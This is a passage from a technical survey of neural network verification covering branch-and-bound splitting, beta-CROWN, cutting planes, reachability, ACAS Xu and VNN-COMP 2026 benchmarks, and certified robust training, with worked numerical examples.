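| −1 to 0 | 1.33 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2.4 |

This also proves y ≤ 2.5 with three pieces. However, input splitting can never prove the exact limit of 2 that neuron splitting proved, no matter how often it halves the ranges. The piece containing the corner (1, 1) always includes inputs on both sides of h2's crease, so its limit stays slightly above 2.

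Splitting the input region tightens the bounds on many neurons at once. It works well when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs gives 32 pieces, while halving the range of every pixel in a 28-by-28 image gives about 10^236. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) left ACAS Xu out of its tests of a neuron-splitting method because those networks need input splitting. For images, neuron splitting is usually better, since a small change to the pixels may leave only a few hundred neurons unstable. A verifier can also combine the two, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines a subproblem as a part of the input region together with a set of fixed neurons.

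### How β-CROWN uses the splits

Fixing a neuron's state also restricts the inputs, but ordinary bound propagation ignores this. For example, suppose a verifier tries to prove y ≥ x1 for the small network by splitting both neurons. When both are inactive, y = 0, so it has to show that −x1 ≥ 0. The original input limits only give −x1 ≥ −1, so the proof fails even though no neurons are left to split. The verifier needs x1 ≤ 0, which follows from the two assumptions for inactive neurons, x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0.

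Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this by multiplying each assumption by a number β ≥ 0 and adding it to the bound. Both sums are at most 0 in this case, so adding them can only lower the right-hand side, and the bound remains valid:

y − x1 ≥ −x1 + β1·(x1 + x2) + β2·(x1 − x2).

With both multipliers at 0, the lower limit is −1, as before. With both at 0.5, the right-hand side is 0, which proves the property in this case. β-CROWN finds good multipliers by gradient ascent, as α-CROWN does for slopes. Every nonnegative multiplier gives a sound bound.

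The multipliers also reveal impossible cases. If x1 lies between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −1 and 1, each neuron can be inactive, but never both at once. If the verifier nevertheless assumes that both are inactive and sets both multipliers to β, it gets

y ≥ β·(x1 + x2) + β·(x1 − x2) = 2β·x1 ≥ β.

This lower bound grows without limit as β increases, which shows that no input belongs to the case. Earlier verifiers based on bound propagation needed a slower linear programming solver to detect empty cases. Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN with branch and bound is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

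### Cutting planes

Splitting removes errors from the relaxation one neuron at a time. A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that holds for the real network but excludes some of the impossible values that the relaxation allows, so it can remove some of these errors without a split. The joint relaxation of the small network's hidden neurons amounts to one cut, h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1.

General-purpose integer programming solvers are good at finding cuts. Zhang and colleagues noticed that these solvers could quickly settle, sometimes without any splitting, some queries on which the leading neural network verifiers timed out. Their method, GCP-CROWN, uses such a solver only to generate cuts. The solver runs on the CPU while a GPU does the splitting and bounding. GCP-CROWN gives each cut a multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for each split. The cuts can connect neurons in any layers and can include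 the yes/no variables that record whether a neuron is active.

The table shows results on a VNN-COMP 2020 network for small colour photographs. Each of the 100 queries had a one-hour limit, and a timeout counts as 3,600 seconds in the average.

| Method | Average time | Average number of subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with linear programming | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| β-CROWN, neurons chosen by BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
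| β-CROWN, neurons chosen by FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |
| GCP-CROWN, neurons chosen by FSB | 4 s | 2,581 | 0% |

β-CROWN examined about 500 times as many subproblems as the linear programming version in about a tenth of the time. Fewer cases are therefore not always better, because the time for each case matters as well. Part of this gain comes from hardware, since β-CROWN runs on a graphics processor and the older method does not. GCP-CROWN then reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of 80 compared with β-CROWN using the same rule for choosing neurons. The fall in average time from 118 to 4 seconds mostly reflects three hard queries, whose timeouts contributed 108 of the 118 seconds.

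### Learning from closed cases

Integer programming solvers are too slow for very large networks, so *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) derives cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself. Suppose its method, BICCOS, proves that no violation exists when neurons A and B are both inactive. Any violation must then have at least one of them active, which gives the cut a + b ≥ 1, where a and b are 1 if the corresponding neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive.

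This cut is useless in the rest of the same search, because every other subproblem already assumes that A or B is active. BICCOS therefore tries to prove the closed case again with fewer assumptions. If assuming that B is inactive is enough, the cut becomes b ≥ 1, which also helps where A is active. BICCOS also begins with several short searches that split on different neurons and share their cuts, then continues with only one of them.

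Zhou and colleagues tested BICCOS on two image benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2024, whose networks have between 14.4 and 31.6 million parameters. It proved 125 properties on the first and 140 on the second, while β-CROWN proved 119 and 135. GCP-CROWN with cuts from an integer programming solver proved 119 and 134, so those cuts did not help on networks of this size.

*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) introduced NeuralSAT, which uses similar information in the form of logical rules. It adapts a standard method from solvers for logical formulas. After closing a case, it records a rule such as "A or B must be active". If a later search assumes that A is inactive, the rule makes B active without another split.

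NeuralSAT also uses the bounds to fix neurons. Duong and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two hidden neurons:

- g1 = ReLU(−0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1)
- g2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- output = −g1 + g2 − 1

Splitting on whether g2 is active is enough to prove that the output is never positive when x1 lies between −1 and 1 and x2 between −2 and 2, without a separate split on g1. If g2 is inactive, the output is at most −1. If g2 is active, then x1 + x2 ≥ 1, so the input to g1 is at least 0.5. That means g1 is active too, and the output is 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 3, which is at most −0.5.

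When a search makes little progress, NeuralSAT can restart with different splits and keep the rules it has learned. Duong and colleagues report that learning and restarts together let NeuralSAT verify 53% more problems on one difficult benchmark.

### Splitting functions other than ReLU

A ReLU has only one sensible place to split, the crease at 0, but a smooth function such as the sigmoid has no crease. Over the range from −2 to 2, the sigmoid's parallel lines computed earlier are 0.342 apart. Splitting at 0 and applying the same method to each half reduces the distance to 0.171. The function is still curved in both halves, so the verifier may have to split the same neuron again. If a property holds with no margin, the splitting can continue forever.

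*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called GenBaB. For each possible range of incoming values, it looks for the splitting point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on both sides. It does this once for each network and stores the results in a table, so looking up a splitting point during verification takes almost no time. GenBaB also handles operations with several inputs, such as the multiplications in transformers. If one value feeds into several nonlinear functions, it adds up their areas, since a single split affects all of them.

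The gain was especially large for a network with four layers of 100 neurons that uses the sine function, where GenBaB raised the share of verified queries from 4% to 60%. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 version of α,β-CROWN still combines GenBaB with β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS.

### Computing the exact set of outputs

Splitting can also produce the complete set of values that a ReLU network can output, known as its reachable set. The verifiers NNV and nnenum do this with star sets. Each point in a star set is a centre plus a combination of fixed directions, with linear constraints on the coefficients. Multiplying by the network's weights and adding biases changes only the centre and the directions, so these steps are exact. At an unstable ReLU, the verifier splits the star into one part where the incoming value is at least 0 and another where it is negative, and sets the neuron's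 output to 0 in the second part.

For the small network, this gives four stars:

| Active neurons | Possible values of (h1, h2) | Range of y |
|---|---|---|
| Both | triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 0 to 2 |
| Only h1 | line from (0, 0) to (2, 0) | 0 to 2 |
| Only h2 | line from (0, 0) to (0, 2) | 0 to 2 |
| Neither | the point (0, 0) | 0 |

Together, the stars show that y can take exactly the values from 0 to 2. This settles both test properties and any other limit on y. If a property is false, the stars also give all the inputs that violate it. For the property y ≤ 1.5, adding the constraint y > 1.5 to the first star leaves the inputs with x1 above 0.75 and x2 between −x1 and x1. The other stars give the remaining violations.

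Branch and bound proved y ≤ 2.5 with three cases, but exact reachability needs all four because it has to describe every output, including those from cases already known to be safe. The number of stars can double with each unstable neuron. A verifier can avoid this growth by keeping a single star and enclosing the ReLU in a triangle instead of splitting it, but the result is then an over-approximation.

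### When time runs out

Even a complete verifier may run out of time and report "unknown", which is neither a proof nor a violation. If the search on the small network stopped after the first split, the upper bounds on y would be 2 in one case and 3 in the other. The verifier would then report "unknown" for y ≤ 2.5, although the property is true.

The work done so far still gives a sound bound, because the worst limit among all the cases applies to the whole region. In the example that limit is 3, which proves y ≤ 3.5. Wang and colleagues used β-CROWN this way, as an incomplete verifier. On a digit network with five layers of 100 neurons, it proved robustness for 69.9% of 1,000 test images, compared with 51.0% for the best other method they tested. Attacks put an upper limit of 84.2% on the true share, so about 14% of the images remained undecided.

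In VNN-COMP, an unknown result scores 0, the same as a timeout, while a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. On one image benchmark from the 2021 competition, GCP-CROWN proved 23 of 30 properties, about twice as many as the best competitors had. An attack had found counterexamples to three others. The last four timed out, so they may be true or false. A longer run might not settle them, because in the worst case each further level of splitting doubles the number of subproblems, and doubling the time limit allows only about one more level.

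## Rules for single decisions in aircraft, power grids and computer systems

To specify the simplest kind of safety property, an expert picks a range of inputs and states what the network must or must not output for them. The ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for the ACAS Xu networks are the standard example. Researchers have tested verifiers on these properties since 2017, so results on them also show how much faster verification has become.

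### The ten ACAS Xu properties

Katz and colleagues looked at plots of the best advisory for each position of the intruder. The advisories form regions that should each be uniform, but a plot of sampled inputs can't prove that they are. The properties are meant to rule out unnecessary turns, inconsistent advisories within a region, and strong turns when the aircraft will stay vertically separated for a long time.

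The table shows three of these rules as constraints. ρ is the distance to the intruder, θ is the intruder's angle from the aircraft's own heading, and v_own and v_int are the speeds of the aircraft and the intruder. Capital letters stand for fixed numbers. The network advises the option with the lowest score.

| Property | In words | Condition on the input (P) | Unwanted output (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
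| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | ρ ≥ D, v_own ≥ A, v_int ≤ B | score for "clear of conflict" ≥ T |
| 3 | If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | −E ≤ θ ≤ E, and ranges for the other inputs | "clear of conflict" has the lowest score |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises "strong right" | ρ ≤ C, and ranges for the angles that put the intruder on the left and approaching | another advisory scores as low as "strong right" or lower |

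A single inequality describes the unwanted output for property 1. Property 3 takes four inequalities that must all hold, since "clear of conflict" has to score no higher than each of the other four advisories. Property 5 fails if any of the four other advisories scores no higher than "strong right", so a verifier can check it as four separate queries.

In the 2026 competition, verifiers checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT) solved all of them. The property holds in 139 of the queries and fails in the other 47.

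The competition's results number the queries without naming the properties. The numbers appear to follow the order of the properties, because the answers then match the pattern that Katz and colleagues found. If so, the 47 violations are as follows:

- Property 2 is false for 39 networks. It states that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score under conditions similar to those of property 1. Katz and colleagues had already found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they tested, but later judged this behaviour acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.
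- Properties 3 and 4 are false for three networks each. Both concern an intruder directly ahead. Katz and colleagues defined them for only 42 of the 45 networks and proved them for all 42, so the violations must come from the three networks they had left out.
- Property 7 is false for its one network. It states that the network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large.
- Property 8 is false for its one network. It states that after a "weak left" advisory and with a large vertical separation, the network either repeats "weak left" or advises "clear of conflict". The counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original lookup table that had also appeared in simulations, and Katz and colleagues planned to fix it by retraining.

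Only the last two violations are therefore clear evidence of unwanted behaviour. The other 45 arise because the property was too strict or because it was checked on a network it was not written for. The number of violated properties is a poor measure of how dangerous a system is unless someone who knows the system examines the counterexamples.

### From days to seconds

In 2017, general-purpose solvers could hardly handle these networks. Katz and colleagues tested five of them on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours per query. Each query asked whether one score could reach a certain value, and the answer was always yes. The best of the five solved three queries. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one.

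The ten real properties took Reluplex much longer. It proved property 1 for 41 networks in a total of about 110 hours and timed out on the other four. In 2026, PyRAT proved property 1 for each of the 45 networks in under three seconds, assuming the properties are numbered the same way. The table compares Reluplex with Vibecheck on the properties that concern a single network.

| Property | Answer | Reluplex, 2017 | Vibecheck, 2026 |
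|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | holds | 5.4 hours | 5.9 s |
| 6 | holds | 50 hours | 8.4 s |
| 7 | violated | timed out | 1.5 s |
| 8 | violated | 11 hours | 1.3 s |
| 9 | holds | 28 hours | 4.8 s |
| 10 | holds | 5.5 hours | 4.6 s |

The organisers limited each query to 116 seconds so that all 186 queries would fit into six hours, which was therefore more time than the best tools needed. Some of the improvement comes from hardware, since Vibecheck runs on a graphics processor and Reluplex was a proof of concept built around a linear programming solver. Hardware alone is unlikely to explain the improvement on property 6, which was by a factor of more than 20,000.

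Better bounds matter a lot here. Katz and colleagues noticed that once Reluplex had split on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds often fixed all the others. But bounds without splitting aren't enough. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the 2026 competition, never splits. It searches for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds with optimised slopes, and it proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold.

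### Writing a dangerous situation as linear constraints

Most verifiers are designed for conditions P and Q built from linear inequalities. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) considers only such properties and notes that many properties of interest seem to fit this form. A range for each input fits because it takes two inequalities per input. Many dangerous situations don't fit, so the expert has to approximate them.

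Suppose a rule should apply whenever the intruder is between 500 and 1,000 metres away and at most 100 metres to either side of the line straight ahead. The sideways distance is ρ·sin θ, which is not linear in ρ and θ. The expert could instead choose a fixed range for the angle:

- An angle of up to 11.5 degrees covers the whole corridor. At 1,000 metres, however, it also includes intruders as much as 200 metres to the side.
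- An angle of up to 5.7 degrees never leaves the corridor. At 500 metres, however, it covers only intruders within 50 metres of the line and misses the rest.

Cutting the distance into shorter ranges, each with its own limit on the angle, reduces both errors. It also means more queries.

Another option is to move the difficult formula into the network. A competition benchmark about power grids adds layers that compute sines, cosines and squares, so that the property becomes a simple limit on the output. In a benchmark about steering an aircraft along a taxiway, the allowed output depends on the input, so an added connection carries the inputs through to the output layer. VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of the competition's file format that came out in 2026, can express nonlinear conditions directly, which should make some of these workarounds unnecessary, but the verifier still has to handle the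 nonlinear formula, whether it is in the network or in the property.

### Regions that are too wide or too narrow

An input region that is too wide produces counterexamples that don't matter. Suppose the inputs of the small network from the first section stay between −1 and 1, but the expert allows them to range from −2 to 2. At (2, 0) the output is 4, which violates y ≤ 3.5 and y ≤ 2.5, but this input never occurs. Wide regions are also harder to verify because more neurons are unstable. Katz and colleagues attribute the timeout on property 7 partly to its large input region.

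A region that is too narrow is worse, because the result is a correct proof that looks reassuring. In the altered version of the small network, a third neuron raises the output only when x1 + x2 exceeds 1.99. If the expert stops the region at x1 = 0.99, that neuron always outputs zero within the region, and a verifier will correctly prove y ≤ 2.5. The fault at (1, 1) is just outside the region, so no verifier can detect it with this query.

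An expert who is unsure should therefore make the region too wide and then examine the counterexamples. This works only if there are few enough to examine and the expert doesn't get into the habit of dismissing them. The choice of unwanted outputs can also be too strict or too permissive, so Marzari and colleagues propose several levels of safety.

### Three other applications in the 2026 competition

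Several other benchmarks contain the same kind of rule for networks that are larger or more complicated than the ACAS Xu networks. The table gives the best result any tool achieved in 2026. Parameters are weights and biases.

| Application | Networks | Parameters per network | Inputs | Queries | Proven | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
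| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 3 | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Power flow | 9 | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Database and video streaming components | 11 | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 194 | 0 | 0 |

**Remaining life of aircraft parts.** Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, contributed three convolutional networks that use sensor readings from several consecutive moments to estimate how long a mechanical part will last. An airline could use such an estimate to replace a part when it is worn instead of on a fixed schedule, and an onboard version could show pilots a part's condition during flight.

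Collins proposed three types of property. The "if-then" properties most resemble the ACAS Xu rules. They require the estimated life to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges. Of the other two types, one concerns small changes around a particular reading, and the other concerns whether the estimate moves in the right direction when a reading shifts. A script generates these properties around randomly chosen test inputs, so an expert chooses the type of rule but not each case.

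Seven tools solved all 62 queries. That is a good result for networks with hundreds of inputs, but the robustness properties let only 2 to 16 of the inputs vary. The tests by Troxell and colleagues suggested that the number of inputs that affect the result matters more than the total number. The published totals combine the three types, so it is unclear how many of the 17 violations concern the if-then rules.

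**Power flow.** Grid operators have to decide how much each generator should produce so that supply meets demand without overloading any lines. The underlying optimisation problem is called AC optimal power flow, and a trained network can predict a solution. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory proposed a benchmark that asks how badly such a prediction can break the physical rules. They check four types of rule:

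- The power entering and leaving each point in the grid balances.
- The flow on each line stays within its limits.
- Each generator stays within its range.
- The voltage at each point stays within its range.

The predictions rarely satisfy every rule exactly, so the property only requires the worst violation to stay within a tolerance. The input region consists of small changes to a demand pattern that has a valid solution.

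α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 queries and Vibecheck solved 66. NeuralSAT and PyRAT, which did about as well as them on ACAS Xu, solved 48 and 40. The sines, cosines and squares in the extra layers are probably the reason, since many verifiers were built mainly for ReLUs.

The benchmark's developers set the tolerance and the size of the input region by checking whether a simple attack could easily find a violation. These proofs therefore show that the error stays below a limit chosen to make an interesting test, and a grid operator might not accept that limit. The developers also say that the changes in demand do not exactly match physical laws. An engineer would have to choose the tolerance and the region size again for a real grid.

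**Learned components of databases.** Some databases can replace parts of their ordinary code with small networks. A learned index predicts where a record is stored, and a cardinality estimator predicts how many records match a search. The α,β-CROWN developers and researchers at Northeastern University proposed a benchmark that includes both kinds of network, as well as networks that choose the quality of streamed video. They proposed it because a network's output can be arbitrary and may cause unexpected problems in the system around it.

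For a learned index, the rule is a list of input ranges, each paired with a range in which the prediction must fall. This limits the error, which reduces how much of the database has to be searched. If the prediction is never off by more than 100 places, for example, the search has to cover only 100 places on either side. The required output comes from the stored data, so the specification needs much less judgement than a rule about aircraft. The rules for the other networks also limit the error, and they require that a larger input lead to a larger output.

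α,β-CROWN was the only tool that proved all 194 properties. Vibecheck proved 184, PyRAT 163 and NeuralSAT 121. The team that wrote the benchmark also wrote the winning tool, which may have helped, although the other teams could see the benchmark before they submitted. A more important limitation is that the developers simplified the networks for the competition. A real learned index uses a tree of networks, where each network's output decides which one runs next. Most tools could not handle this switch, so the developers trained one larger network to replace the tree, and the proofs apply only to that replacement.

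### Estimating braking distance

Before an aircraft lands, a warning system can compare its stopping distance with the length of the runway and tell the pilots to go around if the runway is too short. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* considers a network that replaces the usual calculation to save computing power and time. The worked example has six inputs (weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope), each scaled to between −1 and 1, and four hidden layers of three ReLU neurons. The property to verify is that the network's estimate always stays below the runway length of 2,500, so that the landing is always approved.

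If a, b and c are the neurons in the last hidden layer, the estimate is roughly

2.278·a − 0.181·b + 16.663·c.

Neuron b always outputs zero because it has no bias and all its incoming weights are negative. Interval bounds allow a to reach 1,054 and c to reach 191. Together, these bounds give an estimate of up to about 5,586, so the interval analysis raises an alarm.

The alarm is false. The neuron a rises with all three neurons of the layer before, while c falls when two of those neurons rise, so a and c can't both be at their highest. A single split on c is enough to prove the property:

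1. If c is inactive, the estimate is 2.278·a. This is at most 2.278 × 1,054, or about 2,401.
2. If c is active, we can replace a and c with linear formulas and substitute back to the second hidden layer, using a straight line on the safe side of each ReLU. Most of the terms cancel. If p, q and r are the neurons of that layer, the estimate is at most 180 − 0.9·p + 47.4·q − 74.9·r. None of the three is ever negative, and intervals show that q is at most 27.34, so the estimate is at most about 1,476.

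Both limits are below 2,500, so the network approves the landing for every input in the region.

This proof rules out unnecessary warnings, but the opposite mistake is much more dangerous. A network that underestimates the braking distance may approve a landing on a runway that is too short. To rule that out, an expert has to describe a set of conditions in which the aircraft can't stop in time, and then prove that the network never approves a landing under those conditions. This requires a trusted model of the braking distance, such as the calculation that the network was meant to replace. ACAS Xu also requires a trusted reference, and engineers can use the original lookup table to determine which advisory to expect.

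### Proofs as evidence for certification

These proofs have their most obvious use in aviation, where a manufacturer has to convince an authority that a system is safe before it can fly. Collins Aerospace states in its description of the remaining-life benchmark that safety-critical aircraft functions based on machine learning will need high-assurance design and verification methods to get approval. Among other things, a manufacturer has to show that the system has no "unintended functionalities", meaning behaviour that nobody asked for.

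In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, and the manufacturer Collins published a joint technical report on using formal methods, the mathematical techniques that include verification, to gain assurance about trained networks. The report shows that the regulator takes the idea seriously, but a joint study is still a long way from a rule allowing such proofs as evidence or an approved product that relies on them.

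The aircraft networks in this section are also at an early stage. Katz and colleagues verified a prototype that engineers were exploring as a replacement for the ACAS Xu table. Collins presents its networks as a realistic case for future avionics, and Urban's worked example has only 12 hidden neurons. None of these results involves a certified aircraft system that relies on a proof about a neural network.

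An authority would also have to accept the properties themselves. For ACAS Xu, verifiers now need only seconds per query, but people who knew the system had to work out that most of the violations were harmless. The manufacturer would have to explain why the chosen regions cover the dangerous situations and why the remaining inputs are safe without a proof, because a verifier can't establish either.

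## Robustness to small changes in the input

A network is locally robust around a given input if it makes the same decision for every input within a small distance of it. Specifying this property requires much less knowledge than writing the rules for aircraft and power grids, which came from people who knew those systems well. A user only has to choose a reference input, a way to measure distance, and a maximum distance, called the radius. A script can turn a test set into thousands of such queries, which helps explain why researchers verify this property more than any other. Ladner and colleagues list 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition, and about half of them test whether changes to a given image or sentence can alter a network's answer.

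### The query for a classifier

For a reference image whose correct class is c, the two conditions of the query are:

- P: every input value lies within the radius ε of its value in the reference image.
- Q: at least one other class scores as high as c or higher.

P consists of two linear inequalities for each input value, and Q has one for each rival class. With ten classes, the verifier has to show that the score of c stays higher than the other nine, and it can check each comparison separately. Other tasks need a different Q. For example, one competition benchmark for networks that draw boxes around objects requires that at least one box still has the same object label with enough confidence.

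Many experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. An image file stores these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the network receives them divided by 255. A radius of 2/255 therefore lets every value rise or fall by up to two steps, less than 1% of the full range. People normally can't see such a small change. But each value can change independently and has five options even if we count only whole steps, so the region contains up to about 10^2147 images.

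The assumption that the right answer stays the same throughout the region is reasonable for a radius of 2/255 but not for a radius of 1, which would include every possible image.

Suppose the small network from the first section classifies an input as "high" when y exceeds 1 and "low" otherwise. At the input (0.75, 0.25), y is 1.5, so the decision is "high". If each input can change by up to d, both hidden neurons stay active as long as d is at most 0.25. In that range y = 2·x1, so the lowest output is 1.5 − 2d, and the decision is robust for every d below 0.25. Interval bounds treat the two neurons as independent and give a lower limit of 1.5 − 4d, which proves robustness only for d below 0.125.

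### Putting the bounds into training

The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves locally robust. Robustness alone is not enough because, as Singh and colleagues point out, a network that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust but has very low accuracy.

Adversarial training makes networks more robust by training them on images that an attack has altered to cause mistakes. The resulting networks resist known attacks well, but verifiers can rarely prove that they are robust. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) tried the verifier α,β-CROWN on the first ten test images for each of five such networks. It could not prove robustness for any of the images within 1,000 seconds each.

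Certified training instead includes a verifier's bounds in the training process. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network favours the wrong class. With two classes, a common choice is

loss = log(1 + e^(−m)),

where m is the margin by which the correct score exceeds the other. With more classes, there is one exponential for each rival. To make the network robust, one would like to reduce the largest loss anywhere in the region around each training image. Computing that exactly is as hard as verification itself. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes two approximations that enclose it:

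loss at the attack's image ≤ worst loss in the region ≤ loss from the verifier's bounds.

For the small network at (0.75, 0.25) with d = 0.2, the values are:

| | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged input | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Worst input in the region | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Interval bounds | −0.3 | 0.85 |

The interval margin is negative, so intervals can't prove robustness here even though the decision is robust. Training can fix this by changing the weights. Suppose the two hidden neurons have weights w and −w on x2, instead of 1 and −1. For w between 0 and 1, the interval margin is then 0.1 − 0.4·w. Reducing w lowers the interval loss, so training moves w towards 0. At w = 0 the interval margin is 0.1, which equals the true worst-case margin, and interval analysis can prove robustness with very little computation.

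However, the network now ignores x2. At the input (0.2, 1), the original network outputs 1.2 ("high"), but the new one outputs 0.4 ("low"). If "high" was correct, the change has caused a mistake on an ordinary input. Real networks also tend to lose accuracy when certified training makes them easier to bound.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe several versions of the loss. The original interval method, which Gowal and colleagues introduced, uses

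κ·(ordinary loss) + (1 − κ)·(interval loss).

During training, κ falls from 1 to 0 while the radius grows from zero to its final size, because training is unstable if it starts with the full radius. A more recent method called MTL-IBP replaces the ordinary loss with the loss at the attack's image:

α·(interval loss) + (1 − α)·(attack loss).

Another method, SABR, computes intervals only for a smaller box around the image found by the attack. Both methods can underestimate the worst loss in the region, but the final guarantee is still sound because a verifier checks the trained network on the whole region.

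The weight of the interval loss, α, can be very small. Melis and colleagues tested values between 0.0005 and 0.05 in a similar method. As they reduced α, accuracy on unchanged images rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Tighter bounds prove more properties of a given network, but Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that they work less well in training. They trained the same small convolutional network with five types of bound on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and allowed each pixel to change by 0.3. They measured tightness by recording how many images each type could certify at different radii on an ordinary trained network. A higher score in the table means tighter bounds.

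| Bounds used in training | Tightness score | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals for unstable neurons, exact formulas for the others) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN with interval limits on hidden neurons | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Intervals were the loosest and gave the best result. They also came first in five of six comparisons across four image collections.

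If one type of bound is always tighter than another, it certifies every image that the looser type certifies on the same network. Its best possible network therefore certifies at least as many images as the looser type's best. But training doesn't find this network. Training improves the weights in small steps based on the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to tiny changes in the weights. Jovanović and colleagues identify two features of tighter bounds that can make gradients misleading.

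The first is that some bounds jump. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where w is a weight that training can change. For every w between −1 and 1 the true minimum is 1, and intervals give exactly that. CROWN's choice of lower line, however, changes at w = 0, where the ReLU's input range is symmetric around zero:

- If w is 0 or slightly negative, it uses the line 0, and the lower limit on the output is 1.
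- If w is slightly positive, it uses the line x + w, and the lower limit is w, which is close to 0.

The limit therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w passes zero. The gradient is zero just before the drop, so it does not indicate that the drop is near. A large network can have a drop like this at every unstable neuron.

The bounds can also depend on the weights in a very complicated way. The slope of the upper line in DeepZ and CROWN, u/(u − l), depends on the neuron's limits l and u, which depend on earlier weights. Later layers then use the result to compute further slopes. The final bound is a ratio of polynomials in the size of a weight change, and the degree of these polynomials can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Jovanović and colleagues derive a formula that gives a degree of up to 60,000 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. With intervals the degree is always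 1, because they use only sums and ReLUs. High-degree functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

This explanation fits the results. hBox has jumps but a simple dependence on the weights, DeepZ has no jumps but a complicated dependence, and both did worse than intervals in all six comparisons. But these types of bound differ in several ways, so a more direct test added artificial jumps to deliberately loosened intervals. At one level of looseness, 80.0% of images were certifiable after training without jumps, 81.8% with a few jumps, and only 57.0% with about a thousand times as many. Frequent jumps can therefore do serious harm, though a few did none.

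Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter bounds, but removing one problem often made another worse, and no repaired version beat intervals. Combining different types of bound during training can sometimes help. Melis and colleagues cite earlier research that provides another part of the explanation. It found that interval training produces networks with tight interval bounds, while training with tighter relaxations does not. In the example above, reducing w also tightens the interval bounds.

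### Certified accuracy in 2026

Konstantin Kaulen trained a set of networks with MTL-IBP and contributed them to the 2026 competition. The table compares two of them with other CIFAR-10 results that Melis and colleagues collected or produced. All values are percentages.

| Method | Standard accuracy, 2/255 | Certified accuracy, 2/255 | Standard accuracy, 8/255 | Certified accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
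| Original interval training | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| MTL-IBP, earlier benchmark | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |
| MTL-IBP, 2026 competition | 83.54 | 66.04 | 57.19 | 35.49 |

CC-Dist (De Palma) and AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) both start with an adversarially trained network, the teacher, and train a second network to imitate it while keeping the second network's own interval bounds tight. In CC-Dist the second network imitates the values in the teacher's last hidden layer, and in AD-CERT it imitates the teacher's class probabilities. SortNet, unlike these two, doesn't use ReLUs, and its design limits how quickly the output can change as the input changes.

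At 2/255, the competition network has the highest standard and certified accuracy in the table. At 8/255, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the ReLU networks, but it leads the original interval method by only 0.56 percentage points. With 10,000 test images, chance alone can easily change a result by half a point. SortNet's lead of more than 4 points is too large to be explained by chance.

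Kaulen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the larger radius. They tuned four methods with the same search procedure and compared the range of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods, including the original interval method, produced some of the best trade-offs, and the differences were small. At 2/255, the newer methods were clearly better. SABR was strongest when standard accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP reached the highest certified accuracy by a small margin.

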